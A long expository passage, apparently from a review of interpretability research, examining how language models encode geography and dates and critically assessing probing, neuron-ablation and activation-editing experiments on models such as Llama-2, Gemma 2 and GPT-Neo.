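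A probe that reads such waves can still fail a block hold-out. For example, on an invented timeline from 1800 to 2000, a probe fitted to this first component alone, using only the years 1850 to 1950, is accurate to about four years within that range. The wave levels off after 1950, however, so the probe places the year 2000 at about 1949. A probe with more components can fit the known years more closely, but the fit does not constrain its predictions outside them. This is another reason why the failure of Barenholtz's probes on unseen continents does not by itself rule out a smooth arrangement of places.

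### Checks on years and states

Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted waves with vectors trained on Wikipedia. If two components are waves of different frequencies, plotting one against the other should give a looping figure called a Lissajous curve. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 traced Lissajous curves with the predicted shapes. Karkada and colleagues attributed kinks in the curves at the two world wars to the large number of articles about those wars.

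They then fitted probes to the years 1900 to 2020. They used 60 randomly chosen years for fitting and 60 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. As they added components, the error on the fitted years fell at about the rate their law predicted, although they had proved it only for a repeating line. With 60 components, a probe could fit its 60 years perfectly, but its error on the test years rose sharply. A penalty on large weights removed this increase. Because the test years were drawn at random from the same range, the experiment did not test whether a probe could date an unseen period.

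The same curve appeared in the activations of Gemma 2, a Google language model with two billion parameters, when the prompt was "In the year" followed by a date. The curve was less clean than in the word vectors. Gemma processes each digit as a separate token, and years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar activations.

Places are harder to analyse because they do not lie on an even grid, so there is no exact formula for the waves. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues made a table in which the association between two states fell exponentially with the distance between their centres, then computed the table's eigenvectors numerically. They chose the table's two constants by eye and reported that the results did not depend much on them. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the country, and the researchers found similar patterns in word vectors,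 in Gemma 2 and in the embedding model EmbeddingGemma.

The state comparison is weaker evidence than the year comparison. For months and years, Karkada and colleagues directly tested whether co-occurrence depends only on distance, but for states they only compared maps of the patterns. Their prompt, "The location of the US state" followed by a name, may itself have brought out geography. They also left out Gemma's first component because it mainly separated states with two-token names from the rest.

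Translation symmetry also implies that two towns 50 kilometres apart co-occur equally often whether or not a border runs between them, which is unlikely in real text. If co-occurrence depended mainly on which countries two towns were in, but neighbouring countries still appeared together more often than distant ones, the leading patterns would rise and fall across the map in steps. With one point per state, a few slow patterns would look the same whether the underlying change was stepped or smooth. The slow patterns are still evidence against the unrelated country features that Gurnee and Tegmark considered, because those features would not produce them.

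### Removing the months' co-occurrences

To test whether the circle of months depends only on how often months appear together, Karkada and colleagues set every month-with-month value in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if the months co-occurred exactly as often as chance would predict. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers for the whole vocabulary. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors nearly reproduced the original values. They left "May" out when computing the components because its vector mostly reflects the verb.

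They changed values in the co-occurrence table but kept the sentences. For instance, if a sentence mentions June, August and beaches, the link between June and August is deleted, but the links between each month and "beaches" remain. These indirect links were enough to reproduce the circle of months. The circle also appeared in a smaller table containing only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the links between months deleted. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months were not in order. Including more words alongside the months improved the reconstruction, and it improved faster with strongly seasonal words than with random ones.

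Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects many words at once. Each word has a season in which it is most frequent, and its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr)$$

where $t_i$ is the word's peak and $g$ is positive near the peak and negative far from it. Suppose that "ski" and "December" are both 1.5 times as frequent as usual in the winter half of the year and half as frequent as usual in the summer half. If the two words are otherwise independent, their co-occurrence relative to chance is the average over the two halves:

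$$\frac{1.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{2} = 1.25$$

"Ski" and "August" peak in opposite seasons, and the same calculation gives 0.75. If words' peaks are spread evenly through the year, averaging over the whole year in this way gives a co-occurrence that depends only on the time between two words' peaks. Translation symmetry then follows from the hidden variable and no longer has to be assumed separately.

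The hidden variable also explains why the deletion had so little effect. With 1,000 seasonal words, their part of the table has a million values, and only 144 of them are for pairs of months. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion stays the same size. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for vectors of fixed length, the deletion's effect disappears as the number of such words grows. This depends on compression, because vectors long enough to reproduce every value in the table would also reproduce the zeros.

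Avery and colleagues found that standard methods needed nearby cities to appear together more often, but their artificial text had no river names or other local words to link cities indirectly. In ordinary text, such words could link nearby cities as "ski" and "beach" link months. Karkada and colleagues suggested that the same argument applies to geography, although their removal experiment covered only months. Such indirect links would fit Barenholtz's finding that deleting country names and other obvious geographic vocabulary from word vectors removed only a small part of the coordinate information.

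### From word vectors to language models

The theorems are about word vectors, and they assume that the table has no negative eigenvalues. In the Wikipedia table, about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues showed that a weaker assumption is enough for the waves to appear. Their formulas usually gave the right frequencies and relative sizes for the components, but the wrong overall scale because of the negative eigenvalues.

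They have no corresponding proof for language models and only observed that the models' activations have similar shapes. They cite research showing that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complex patterns, so later layers may build on a geometry that comes from co-occurrence. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also gives some theoretical support. It analyses a simplified model that predicts the next token, and derives concepts as principal components of the training statistics.

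The theory does not account for context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the word "May" alone, its activation stayed out of place among those of the other months at every layer. When "May" followed the words "The month of the year is", the distortion faded through successive layers. A co-occurrence table cannot explain this change because it has only one row for "may", whatever the sentence.

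Karkada and colleagues suggest that the geometry largely does not depend on a model's architecture. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because it describes two types of small network that were trained on the same data and predicted equally well but arranged the information differently. The networks learned to predict each move of a random walker, which had to reach a set point on a grid after 20 steps. Transformers, the type of network behind Llama-2 and Gemma, and older recurrent networks both predicted as accurately as the randomness allowed. A linear probe could read the walker's position and the time from an early stage of the transformers, but the recurrent networks had no separate stage of this kind. The comparison with place names is indirect, because these networks worked out a position from the moves they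 were given, whereas a language model has to recall where a named city is.

### From a flat map to a sphere

The two-dimensional theory treats a map as flat, which is a reasonable approximation for the United States but not for the whole Earth. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument from shifts along a line or grid to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere. If the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the angle between their positions on a sphere, the components of the word vectors are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of waves. These come in groups of increasingly fine patterns, with three in the first group, five in the second and seven in the third.

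The three slowest patterns are the ordinary $x$, $y$ and $z$ coordinates of a point on the sphere. If the symmetry held exactly for places on Earth and the slow patterns came first, three components would be enough to locate every place. A linear probe would also need finer patterns to predict longitude accurately, because longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific. For points spread evenly over the globe, the best weighted sum of the three coordinates accounts for 99 percent of the variance in latitude but only 56 percent in longitude.

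Storan and colleagues tested the theory on the night sky, not on places on Earth. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that the leading components of several language models' activations fitted a sphere better than a flat star chart, and asked whether co-occurrence could explain this. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations from that study, which covered 188 objects in seven models. In five models, the components followed the predicted order, with the most slowly varying patterns first, then finer ones. In Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, the angle between two objects accounted for about half of the variation in how similar their activations were. Mixtral was borderline, and gpt-oss-120b did not fit the prediction.

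The researchers also looked for the sphere in text. From 24 old astronomy books, they selected the four in which objects close together in the sky co-occurred more strongly, a total of 131,000 tokens. Word vectors made from these books placed 39 objects roughly correctly, with an average cosine of 0.55 between predicted and true positions, compared with 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the positions. For Mistral Large 2, the figures were 0.92 and 0.12. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind was enough to match the model, and a large model could easily have had that much in its training data.

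The books are evidence that some writing has the required symmetry, but Storan and colleagues chose them for that symmetry. In a general 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia, they found almost no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky, partly because star names such as Peacock and Mimosa usually mean something else. The explanation therefore requires the models to have learned the statistics of star guides separately from those of other text. This would fit Berdnikov and Liokumovich's finding that the sphere was clear only when the prompt was about nearness in the sky. But a single table of co-occurrences combines all the text, so it cannot explain how a prompt would bring out the statistics of one kind of writing.

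## Changing place representations inside a model

Several groups of researchers have tested whether language models use their place information by editing it while the model runs.

### What an edit has to achieve

Almost any large change to an activation will make a model's answers worse. A large enough distortion of the activation for "Cairo" will stop the model from naming Egypt, whether or not it has a map. An edit is therefore evidence of a map only if it shifts the answers in the expected direction. Changing an activation towards higher latitudes should make the answers more northerly, and a larger change should move them further north.

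One control for general damage is a push of the same size in a random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which is about how models choose the language they write in, uses this control. For a latitude edit, the two versions would be

$$h' = h + s\,d, \qquad h'_{\text{random}} = h + s\,r$$

where $h$ is the activation, $d$ is the latitude direction, $r$ is a random direction, both directions have length 1, and $s$ is the size of the push. With $n$ values in the activation, the cosine between $d$ and $r$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1/64 for Llama-2-7B's 4,096 values. If a push along $d$ raises the probe's latitude estimate by 30 degrees, a random push of the same size changes it by only about half a degree. If the random push spoils the answers just as much, the damage had little to do with latitude.

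Random directions are a weak control, though. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random push may fall mostly along directions that have little effect on later layers. A push towards the wrong city, or along a direction for population, is a stricter control.

### Space neurons in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark looked in individual neurons for evidence that the model uses these representations. In simplified terms, a neuron multiplies the activation by a list of input weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. It then scales its output weights by the result and adds them back to the activation. Both lists are as long as a probe's list of weights, so either can be compared with the probe using cosine similarity. If a neuron's input weights point the same way as the latitude probe, the neuron responds to whatever the probe measures.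 If its output weights point that way, the neuron changes the activation that later layers receive along that direction.

Gurnee and Tegmark picked the neurons whose weights were most similar to their probes, multiplied the activations for their lists of names by those weights, and summed the products. The sums tracked the true locations for every type of place. They called this "very strong evidence" that the model has learned such features and uses them. A neuron's weights, unlike a probe's, come entirely from the model's training. However, the researchers used the probes to choose a few neurons from the roughly 350,000 in the smallest Llama-2, and a neuron that responds only to European places will also correlate with latitude.

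They then ablated two of these space neurons in Llama-2-7B, one at a time, by fixing the neuron's value at zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten contexts in which the loss on the next token increased most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so an increase of 2.1 means this probability fell to about one eighth of its previous value.

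For the first neuron, all ten contexts were about climate. In seven of them, the correct token was "Aw" or "Am", the Köppen codes for tropical savanna and tropical monsoon climates. The other three correct tokens were two temperatures and the month in which a dry season ends. For the second neuron, the correct token was "Europe" in five contexts, such as a sentence about Mount Etna being one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes, and "Western" or "Southern" in two more. The increases ranged from 1.8 to 2.1 for the first neuron and from 1.1 to 2.0 for the second.

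The lists are good evidence that these neurons contribute to some geographic predictions, because such consistent themes would be very unlikely if the neurons had nothing to do with geography. But ablating any neuron would produce a list of ten worst contexts, and the lists do not give the average effect on geographic text or on other text. Gurnee and Tegmark also report no ablations of comparison neurons, although they did use comparison neurons when they adjusted a time neuron. The lists fit neurons that represent categories at least as well as neurons that represent coordinates. A neuron that marks tropical places, or that makes the word "Europe" more likely, would produce the same results. A more informative test would set the climate neuron to a range of values and check whether the predicted code moves from tropical through temperate to polar.

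### Place information spread over many values

A single neuron may also be too small a unit to ablate. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, mapped individual activation values from Mistral-7B, an open French model. They used about 20,000 place names in the United Kingdom, Italy and four American states. For each value they calculated Moran's I, a measure of whether neighbouring places have similar values:

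$$I = \frac{N}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation value for place $i$, $N$ is the number of places, and $w_{ij}$ is positive for neighbouring places and 0 for others. The result is near 0 if the values are scattered at random and approaches 1 if they vary smoothly across the map.

Of the 12,288 values in three layers, 1,841 (15 percent) had a statistically significant score of at least 0.3. Many responded to several unrelated regions. One was high for New York State and Northern Ireland, and rose from northern to southern Italy. Ablating one such value would remove little of the place information, and ablating hundreds would probably damage much else in the model.

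The 15 percent figure is probably too high, because the prompts named the country, province or state, and De Sabbata and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens. The averages for neighbouring Welsh places therefore all included activations from the word "Wales". The north-to-south trend in Italy is better evidence, since the prompts named provinces but not northern or southern Italy.

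De Sabbata and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder, hoping to find features that each had a single meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, most of them zero for any one input. One feature picked out southern Italy, but another was high around both Venice and Liverpool. Only 67 of the 32,768 features had a clear spatial pattern, which the researchers took as a sign that the information is sparse and diffuse. However, 99.5 percent of the features were zero for every place name, and the 67 make up more than 40 percent of the rest, so the count is weak evidence that spatial features are rare. The researchers did not intervene on any of the values or features.

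### Moving cities along a probe's gradient

A probe's direction combines thousands of activation values, so an edit along it can change all of them slightly instead of removing one. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, made such edits in two models with fewer than two billion parameters. DeBERTa-v2 belongs to the BERT family and GPT-Neo to the GPT family. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude to cities in 100 countries, then repeatedly adjusted each city's activation to reduce the probe's error:

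$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(f(h_t), y)}{\partial h_t}$$

Here $f(h_t)$ is the probe's estimate after $t$ steps, $y$ is the true position and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error. The derivative, called the gradient, is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it brings the estimate closer to the true position and adding it makes the estimate worse.

Chen and colleagues first tested their edits on a classifier that they had trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Editing an earlier layer to make the position estimates more accurate also made the classifier more accurate. Edits that made the estimates worse lowered its accuracy, and random noise made no difference, which suggests that the direction of the edit mattered. However, the classifier is not part of the language model. The result shows that the edited information reaches the last layer,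 where another probe can find it, but not that the model would use it to produce a word. The edit also supplies the true coordinates, which give a classifier that can read them much of the information it needs to name the country.

In a more specific test, researchers edited the activation for Tokyo until the probe placed it at Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for South American countries, including Argentina and Brazil, and fell for Japan, China and South Korea. The changes were too small to alter the answer, which remained Japan.

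Chen and colleagues took this shift as evidence of an internal model of space, but a model with unrelated country features would behave in the same way. Suppose an invented model has one such yes-or-no feature for each of 100 countries. A probe with an intercept gives each feature weights equal to the country's distance from the average latitude and longitude. If latitude and longitude are uncorrelated among the countries, the smallest edit that moves the estimate by $\Delta\phi$ degrees of latitude and $\Delta\lambda$ of longitude changes the value for country $c$ by

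$$\Delta v_c = \frac{\Delta\phi\,(\phi_c - \bar\phi)}{100\,\sigma_\phi^2} + \frac{\Delta\lambda\,(\lambda_c - \bar\lambda)}{100\,\sigma_\lambda^2}$$

Here $\phi_c$ and $\lambda_c$ are the country's latitude and longitude, the bars mark averages, and $\sigma_\phi$ and $\sigma_\lambda$ are standard deviations. Let the average position be 20° N, 20° E, with standard deviations of 24 degrees for latitude and 70 for longitude. Moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires then has these effects:

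| Country | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0.07 |
| China | 0 | −0.05 |
| Japan | 1 | 0.93 |

The values for South America rise and those for East Asia fall, but Japan still has the highest value. This geographic pattern appears even though the model contains no map, because the edit writes the probe's weights into the activation and the geography comes from those weights.

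Buenos Aires lies near a corner of the inhabited world, so the country nearest the target is also one of the furthest in the direction of the push. A target nearer the middle of the map, such as Cairo, would separate the two explanations. If a model works out the country from a position, moving Tokyo to Cairo should raise Egypt's score most. In the invented model, that edit leaves Egypt's score almost unchanged and raises the score for the United States by 0.02, because the edit raises scores most for the countries furthest west.

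### The model's own next word

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo's own output. They gave it the name of a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of", and edited the activation at the last token of the name in layer 12 of 24. After 80 steps towards the true position, its accuracy rose by 0.0018, or about one city in 550, and the share of cities with the right country among the model's five most likely words rose by 0.0035. After 80 steps in the opposite direction, both measures fell to nearly zero.

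They suggested that the model was already close to the best it could do, so making the activation more accurate would help little. But the falls they report, of 50 and 70 percentage points, imply that the unedited model put the right country first for only about half of the cities, which left plenty of room for improvement. If GPT-Neo named countries by reading a position from this activation, supplying the true position should have corrected many of the errors, but almost all of them remained. The gain was statistically significant over 100 repetitions, but this shows only that it was not a random fluctuation.

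The asymmetry may have a simpler cause. The size of each step depends on the error, so steps towards the true position get smaller, while steps away from it keep getting larger. If the probe is linear and the error is the squared distance in degrees, each step towards the truth might remove 10 percent of the remaining distance, leaving almost none after 80 steps. Equivalent steps in the other direction would add 10 percent each time, making the distance about 2,000 times as large. A city whose decoded position was 10 degrees off would then be 20,000 degrees off, far outside the range of real coordinates. Later layers would receive an activation unlike any they had processed in training, so accuracy could collapse regardless of what the direction represented.

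A random-direction control could test this explanation, but Chen and colleagues report none for the next-word experiment, which measures the model's own output. Their evidence about that output, which matters most, is therefore the weakest. They do report a control for the added classifier, but the classifier's predictions are not the model's output.

### Shifting the longitude a model states

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* came closer to moving a place's represented location by a chosen amount. The researchers asked Llama-2-13B questions such as "What is the longitude of Tegernsee?" about well-known places and found directions along which its activations varied with its answers. They then shifted the activations of 100 other places along such directions in graded steps and recorded the longitude the model stated. The edits covered five neighbouring layers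 and up to four tokens, because later layers can partly undo a change made at a single point.

The average rank correlation between the strength of the push and the stated longitude was 0.55. The model's answers therefore tended to move in the right direction, but less reliably than for elevation, where the correlation was 0.88. Longitude is harder because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific. The researchers based the range of pushes on the spread of the activations, not on degrees, so the test does not show whether a push equivalent to 20 degrees changes the answer by 20 degrees.

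Edits along the direction for one property also changed the model's answers about others. Across the properties tested in Llama-2-13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property the researchers meant to change and 0.58 for the rest. In the 7B model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Some overlap is reasonable, since higher places tend to have smaller populations. The researchers explain the remaining overlap by suggesting that several properties may share a general direction from small numbers to large ones. If so, an edit meant to move a place east could make the model state a larger longitude without changing where it represents the place. The researchers compared their regressions with shuffled and random data, but they report no comparison with edits along random directions. Asking a question with a non-numerical answer, such as which country Tegernsee is in, would help to distinguish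 a change of location from a change of number.

### Replacing "near" with a distance

Text also describes places by their relation to other places. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 2 processes such relations. They used 249 British towns and cities. One prompt used the phrase "near the city of", and the others gave one of 20 distances, from five miles to a thousand, in phrases such as "two hundred miles from the city of".

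They patched activations from the "near" prompt into the distance prompt, in windows of five layers, and measured whether this brought the next-word probabilities closer to those after "near". The effect was strongest in the first layers, at the last token of the number, such as "hundred". Patching at "miles from" had a weaker effect, spread over more of the model. Longer distances mostly gave stronger effects, but "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles" were exceptions, possibly because writers often use them loosely.

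These preliminary results show where the wording of a relation affects the output. They do not test a map, because the place name is the same in both prompts and its position never changes. The measure compares whole sets of probabilities without checking which cities became more likely. If the model calculates with distances, patching in "near" should replace cities 200 miles away with cities close by. But the same scores could arise if the model simply tends to continue differently after "near" than after a number. The two phrases differ in length, so the patched activations do not line up word for word. The experiment also did not include a patch from an unrelated prompt for comparison.

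### Relocating a taxi in Manhattan

The best-controlled edit of a place representation comes from a network trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan rather than ordinary text. Each route consists of a start, a destination and a list of turns. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the network's activations for each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one vector $u$ per intersection.

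For each test they chose two intersections, X and T, that were both one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi arrived at X, they edited the activation in layer 11:

$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

If the network uses its encoded position, it should now choose the move that would be right from T. It did so in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent when vectors for random intersections were substituted and 0 percent without the edit. Random intersections are a stricter control than random noise because their vectors also represent real places.

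A linear probe could identify the current intersection with 98 percent accuracy, but edits along the directions of such a probe worked at most 59 percent of the time. Directions that are good for reading a position are therefore not always the best for changing it. Chen and colleagues also relied on a probe, which is a reason not to conclude too much from the tiny gain in GPT-Neo.

A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections left out of the fitting set with an R² of 0.988, but Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the taxi network uses these coordinates. Their edit swaps one intersection's vector for another's, and it could work equally well if the network had thousands of separate labels instead of coordinates. Their better evidence for spatial computation is a representation of the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When they held this bearing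 at a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, with a median deviation of 18 degrees. When they removed the bearing, the taxi's moves remained legal, but it often failed to reach distant destinations.

### Checking several answers at once

None of these experiments shifts a language model's representation of a city by a chosen distance and checks whether the model's answers to different questions still agree. That test would be much more informative than seeing one answer change. Suppose a researcher shifts Madrid's represented position 37 degrees east or 20 degrees north. If the model works out all its answers about Madrid from that position, they should change as follows.

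| Question | Madrid, unedited | Moved 37° east | Moved 20° north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby places | Toledo, Segovia | Ankara | Shetland, Orkney |
| Distance to Lisbon | 500 km | 3,600 km | 2,400 km |
| Time zone in winter | UTC+1 | UTC+3 | UTC+0 |
| Summer climate | Hot, dry | Hot, dry | Cool, damp |
| Longest day | 15 hours | 15 hours | 19 hours |
| Population | 3.3 million | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |

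When an edit is meant to move Madrid to Ankara's location, the answers that should stay the same matter as much as those that should change. If the model's answer about Madrid's population also changes, the edit may have turned Madrid into Ankara instead of moving it. Replacing Madrid's activation with Ankara's would make nearly all the geographic answers agree, but it would show only that the activation identifies a city.

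Smaller moves would help show whether the model represents a place as a position or as a set of labels. If it uses a position, half of the eastward move should put Madrid a little south of Naples, and the model should answer as if Madrid were in Italy. A simple mixture of labels for Spain and Turkey would not produce Italy. If the distance to Lisbon changed but the time zone did not, the model might calculate distances from a position and recall time zones from the name of the country.

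Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, ran a related test on small networks trained only on geometry. The networks never received coordinates. They learned from questions such as how far apart two cities are or whether two lines between cities cross, and the 5,075 real cities were identified by code numbers. After training on seven such tasks, one network's activations formed a recognisable world map along their main directions, which was visible without a probe.

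Park then invented Atlantis, a set of 100 cities in the Atlantic, and trained this network further on them, mainly one task at a time. If the network had a single map for all tasks, learning the new cities through one task should have made them usable in the others. Training on angles improved the other six tasks. Training on distances improved only the distance task, and combining distances with another task gave worse results than training on that other task alone.

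A probe fitted to the original cities gave a similar result. Its errors for Atlantis were nearly ten times larger when the extra training included distances. When Park included Atlantis from the start, the probe located its cities as well as any others, so Atlantis's position in the middle of the ocean did not cause the errors.

A network can therefore have a clear map of its existing cities and still fail to add a new one. But this extra training changes the network's parameters, while an activation edit does not. The failure may come from how training stores new cities rather than how the network uses existing ones. Park's network would be well suited to testing this, because a researcher could shift the activation of an existing city and compare the network's answers on all seven tasks with the exact values for the new position.

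## Changing date representations inside a model

Researchers have also changed how language models represent dates internally. Years suit these experiments because a model can state a year as a single number, so researchers can check whether a larger change to the representation produces a later year. Researchers use the word "time" for several different things, so their results are easy to confuse.

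### Three things called time

To answer how old the philosopher Karl Popper was in 1950, a model has to retrieve his birth year, 1902, from his name. The year 1950 is already in the prompt as a number. The year the model treats as the present is neither written in the prompt nor tied to any word in it, but it affects whether the model continues "In 2024 there" with "was" or "will".

A result about one of these years need not hold for the others. A model could arrange written years in order just because it arranges all numbers in order, without linking any of them to Popper. It could also encode the birth years of thousands of people and still represent the current year incorrectly.

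### A neuron that shifts the predicted decade

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for time neurons by comparing each neuron's weights with their probes, as they had for space neurons. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts about a famous song, film and book, each ending "was written in 19", so the next token should be the decade digit. They fixed the neuron at a series of values and recorded the probabilities of the top five tokens. In all three examples, changing this one neuron could change the predicted token. For comparison, they repeated this with nine other neurons from that layer.

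This is a better test than the ablations of space neurons because it covers a range of values and includes comparison neurons. But it uses only three examples, and the nine comparison neurons are arbitrary. Most neurons probably have little to do with dates, so a neuron that responds to digits or to popular music would be a stricter comparison.

Ablating the same neuron gave results that looked less like a timeline. In the ten contexts where the loss rose most, only two of the correct tokens were digits of a year. Seven were parts of titles, mostly of songs and albums. The probability of the correct token fell to between a third and a half of its previous value. Ablating another time neuron, in layer 18, mainly affected record titles, and seven of its ten most affected contexts mentioned a date between 1991 and 1993. A neuron that represents dates could help the model recall a title, because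 the year narrows down the possible albums. But a neuron that responds to the pop music of one period would have the same effect.

### Finding a direction for birth years

The previous section described Heinzerling and Inui's longitude edits in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They studied birth years in more detail. They asked Llama-2-13B when each of 1,000 well-known people was born, using questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" For each person, they recorded the year the model gave and the activation at the last token of the name, about 30 percent of the way through the layers. They used the model's answers, right or wrong, because they wanted to find what controls those answers.

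They found the directions with partial least squares regression. Let $X$ be the table of activations, with one row per person, and $y$ the list of stated years, with the average subtracted from each column. The first direction is

$$w \propto X^\top y$$

Of all directions of the same length, this is the one along which the activations vary most closely in step with the answers, as measured by covariance. The method then subtracts what this direction accounts for and looks for the next one. Principal components ignore the answers and follow only the largest variation in the activations. The difference matters in this invented example with two activation values:

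| Stated birth year | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 10 | −3 |
| 1850 | −10 | −1 |
| 1900 | −10 | 1 |
| 1950 | 10 | 3 |

The first principal component is the first value, which varies most but is unrelated to birth year. It might indicate whether a person is a politician, for example. The years differ from their average by −75, −25, 25 and 75, so $X^\top y$ is 0 for the first value and 500 for the second. Partial least squares therefore picks the second value.

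The regression predicted the stated birth years with an R² of 0.91 using seven such directions. It failed when Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the answers or replaced the activations with random ones. They contrast these few directions with the 50 to 100 principal components that Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed, and conclude that the representation is simpler than it had seemed. The comparison is less informative than it looks, since a linear probe for a single quantity always reads just one direction, and partial least squares needs few directions because it uses the answers to choose them.

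### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

To test whether the directions affect the output, Heinzerling and Inui added multiples of one direction at a time to the activations around a person's name and asked the model for the birth year again. The table gives some of Llama-2-13B's answers for Popper. Strengths of 1 and −1 are the ends of a range based on the data used to find the directions.

| Strength of push | Direction 1 | Direction 5 | Direction 6 |
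|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 1929 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 1929 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1902 |
| 0 (no edit) | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 | 1902 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 1906 |

Direction 5 works best, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the strength of the push and the stated year. Direction 1 matches the model's unedited answers most closely, but it is less reliable for editing. For instance, pushes between −0.4 and −0.7 make the model give 1619 as Popper's birth year, while stronger pushes return the answer to the nineteenth century. Direction 6 has little effect, with a correlation of 0.39.

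The answers move in the right order but not by regular amounts. The strongest forward push along direction 5 adds 110 years, while the strongest backward push removes only 22. The answers also jump between a few years, and 1929 appears in all three columns. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that such jumps come partly from how the model splits numbers into tokens and partly from how often certain numbers occur in its training text. Their edits to the population of Zittau, a German town, show the second effect. The unedited answer was 40,000, and stronger pushes raised it to 1.3 billion, about China's population, and then to 7.5 billion, about the world's.

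For 100 people whose activations were not used to find the directions, the average rank correlation was 0.84 for birth year and 0.90 for the year a person's career began. How well a regression predicted a property did not reliably indicate how well edits to it would work. Elevation was the hardest property to predict, with an R² of 0.43, but edits to it worked much better than edits to longitude, which had an R² of at least 0.79.

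Pushing the model's representation along the birth-year direction also made it give later death years, with a correlation of 0.68. This would be expected if the direction were a timeline, since someone born a century later should also die later, but also if it ran from small numbers to large ones in general, as Heinzerling and Inui suggest. Their average of 0.85 for targeted properties, with a spread of 0.07, also needs some caution. If the spread is a standard deviation, a set of even nine properties could not include one as low as longitude's 0.55.

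Another possible explanation is that the edit changes an answer the model has already computed rather than its representation of Popper. "In what year was" comes before "Karl Popper" in the prompt, so the activation at his name may already contain the answer. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did not have this problem because they worked on names alone. Fitting the directions to bare names and asking the question afterwards would distinguish the two explanations.

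### How models arrange written years

Karkada and colleagues found that word vectors for years follow smooth curves, which they derived from co-occurrence. Other researchers have asked whether language models also space years unevenly, with more room for those near the present. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared the ratings with several measures of distance. One was the difference between the two numbers' logarithms, which often describes how people judge quantities. Another counted how many digits differ. A third used a reference year $R$, close to the present:

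$$d(i,j) = \bigl|\log|R-i| - \log|R-j|\bigr|$$

This applies to two years on the same side of $R$. For years on opposite sides, the distance is the sum of the two logarithms. With $R$ = 2025, the distance between 1925 and 2015 is 2.3, while the distance between 1625 and 1715 is 0.25, although both pairs are 90 years apart.

The distance with a reference year predicted the ratings best in most models, but when Li and colleagues replaced "year" with "number" in the prompt, the ordinary logarithmic distance did best in most of them. The models therefore rated the same digits differently when the prompt called them years, so they were not just comparing numbers.

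The evidence for 2025 as the reference year is weaker. Li and colleagues used it for every model, but when they looked for the period in which each model rated neighbouring years as least alike, they got 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2024 for GPT-4o. Their formula also gives odd distances around the reference year, placing 2015 further from 2035 (4.6) than from 1625 (3.7).

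Uneven spacing could come directly from the training text. Li and colleagues found that embedding models also place years in the distant past close together, and do the same with future years. They suggest that future years look alike because writers describe few distinct events in them. This uneven spacing is hard to reconcile fully with translation symmetry, under which 1625 and 1635 would be as closely linked as 2005 and 2015. The two results may differ because Karkada and colleagues measured co-occurrence relative to chance, which corrects for how often people mention each year, while a model's ratings may reflect how much it has learned about the years.

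How a model splits a date into tokens also matters. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect with 15,000 questions in five languages about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. They scored how badly each model's tokens break up a date. In Hausa, for example, Gemma 3 splits the month "Oktoba" into "O", "kt" and "oba". They also fitted linear probes to the activations for dates and used R² to measure how closely the dates follow a straight line.

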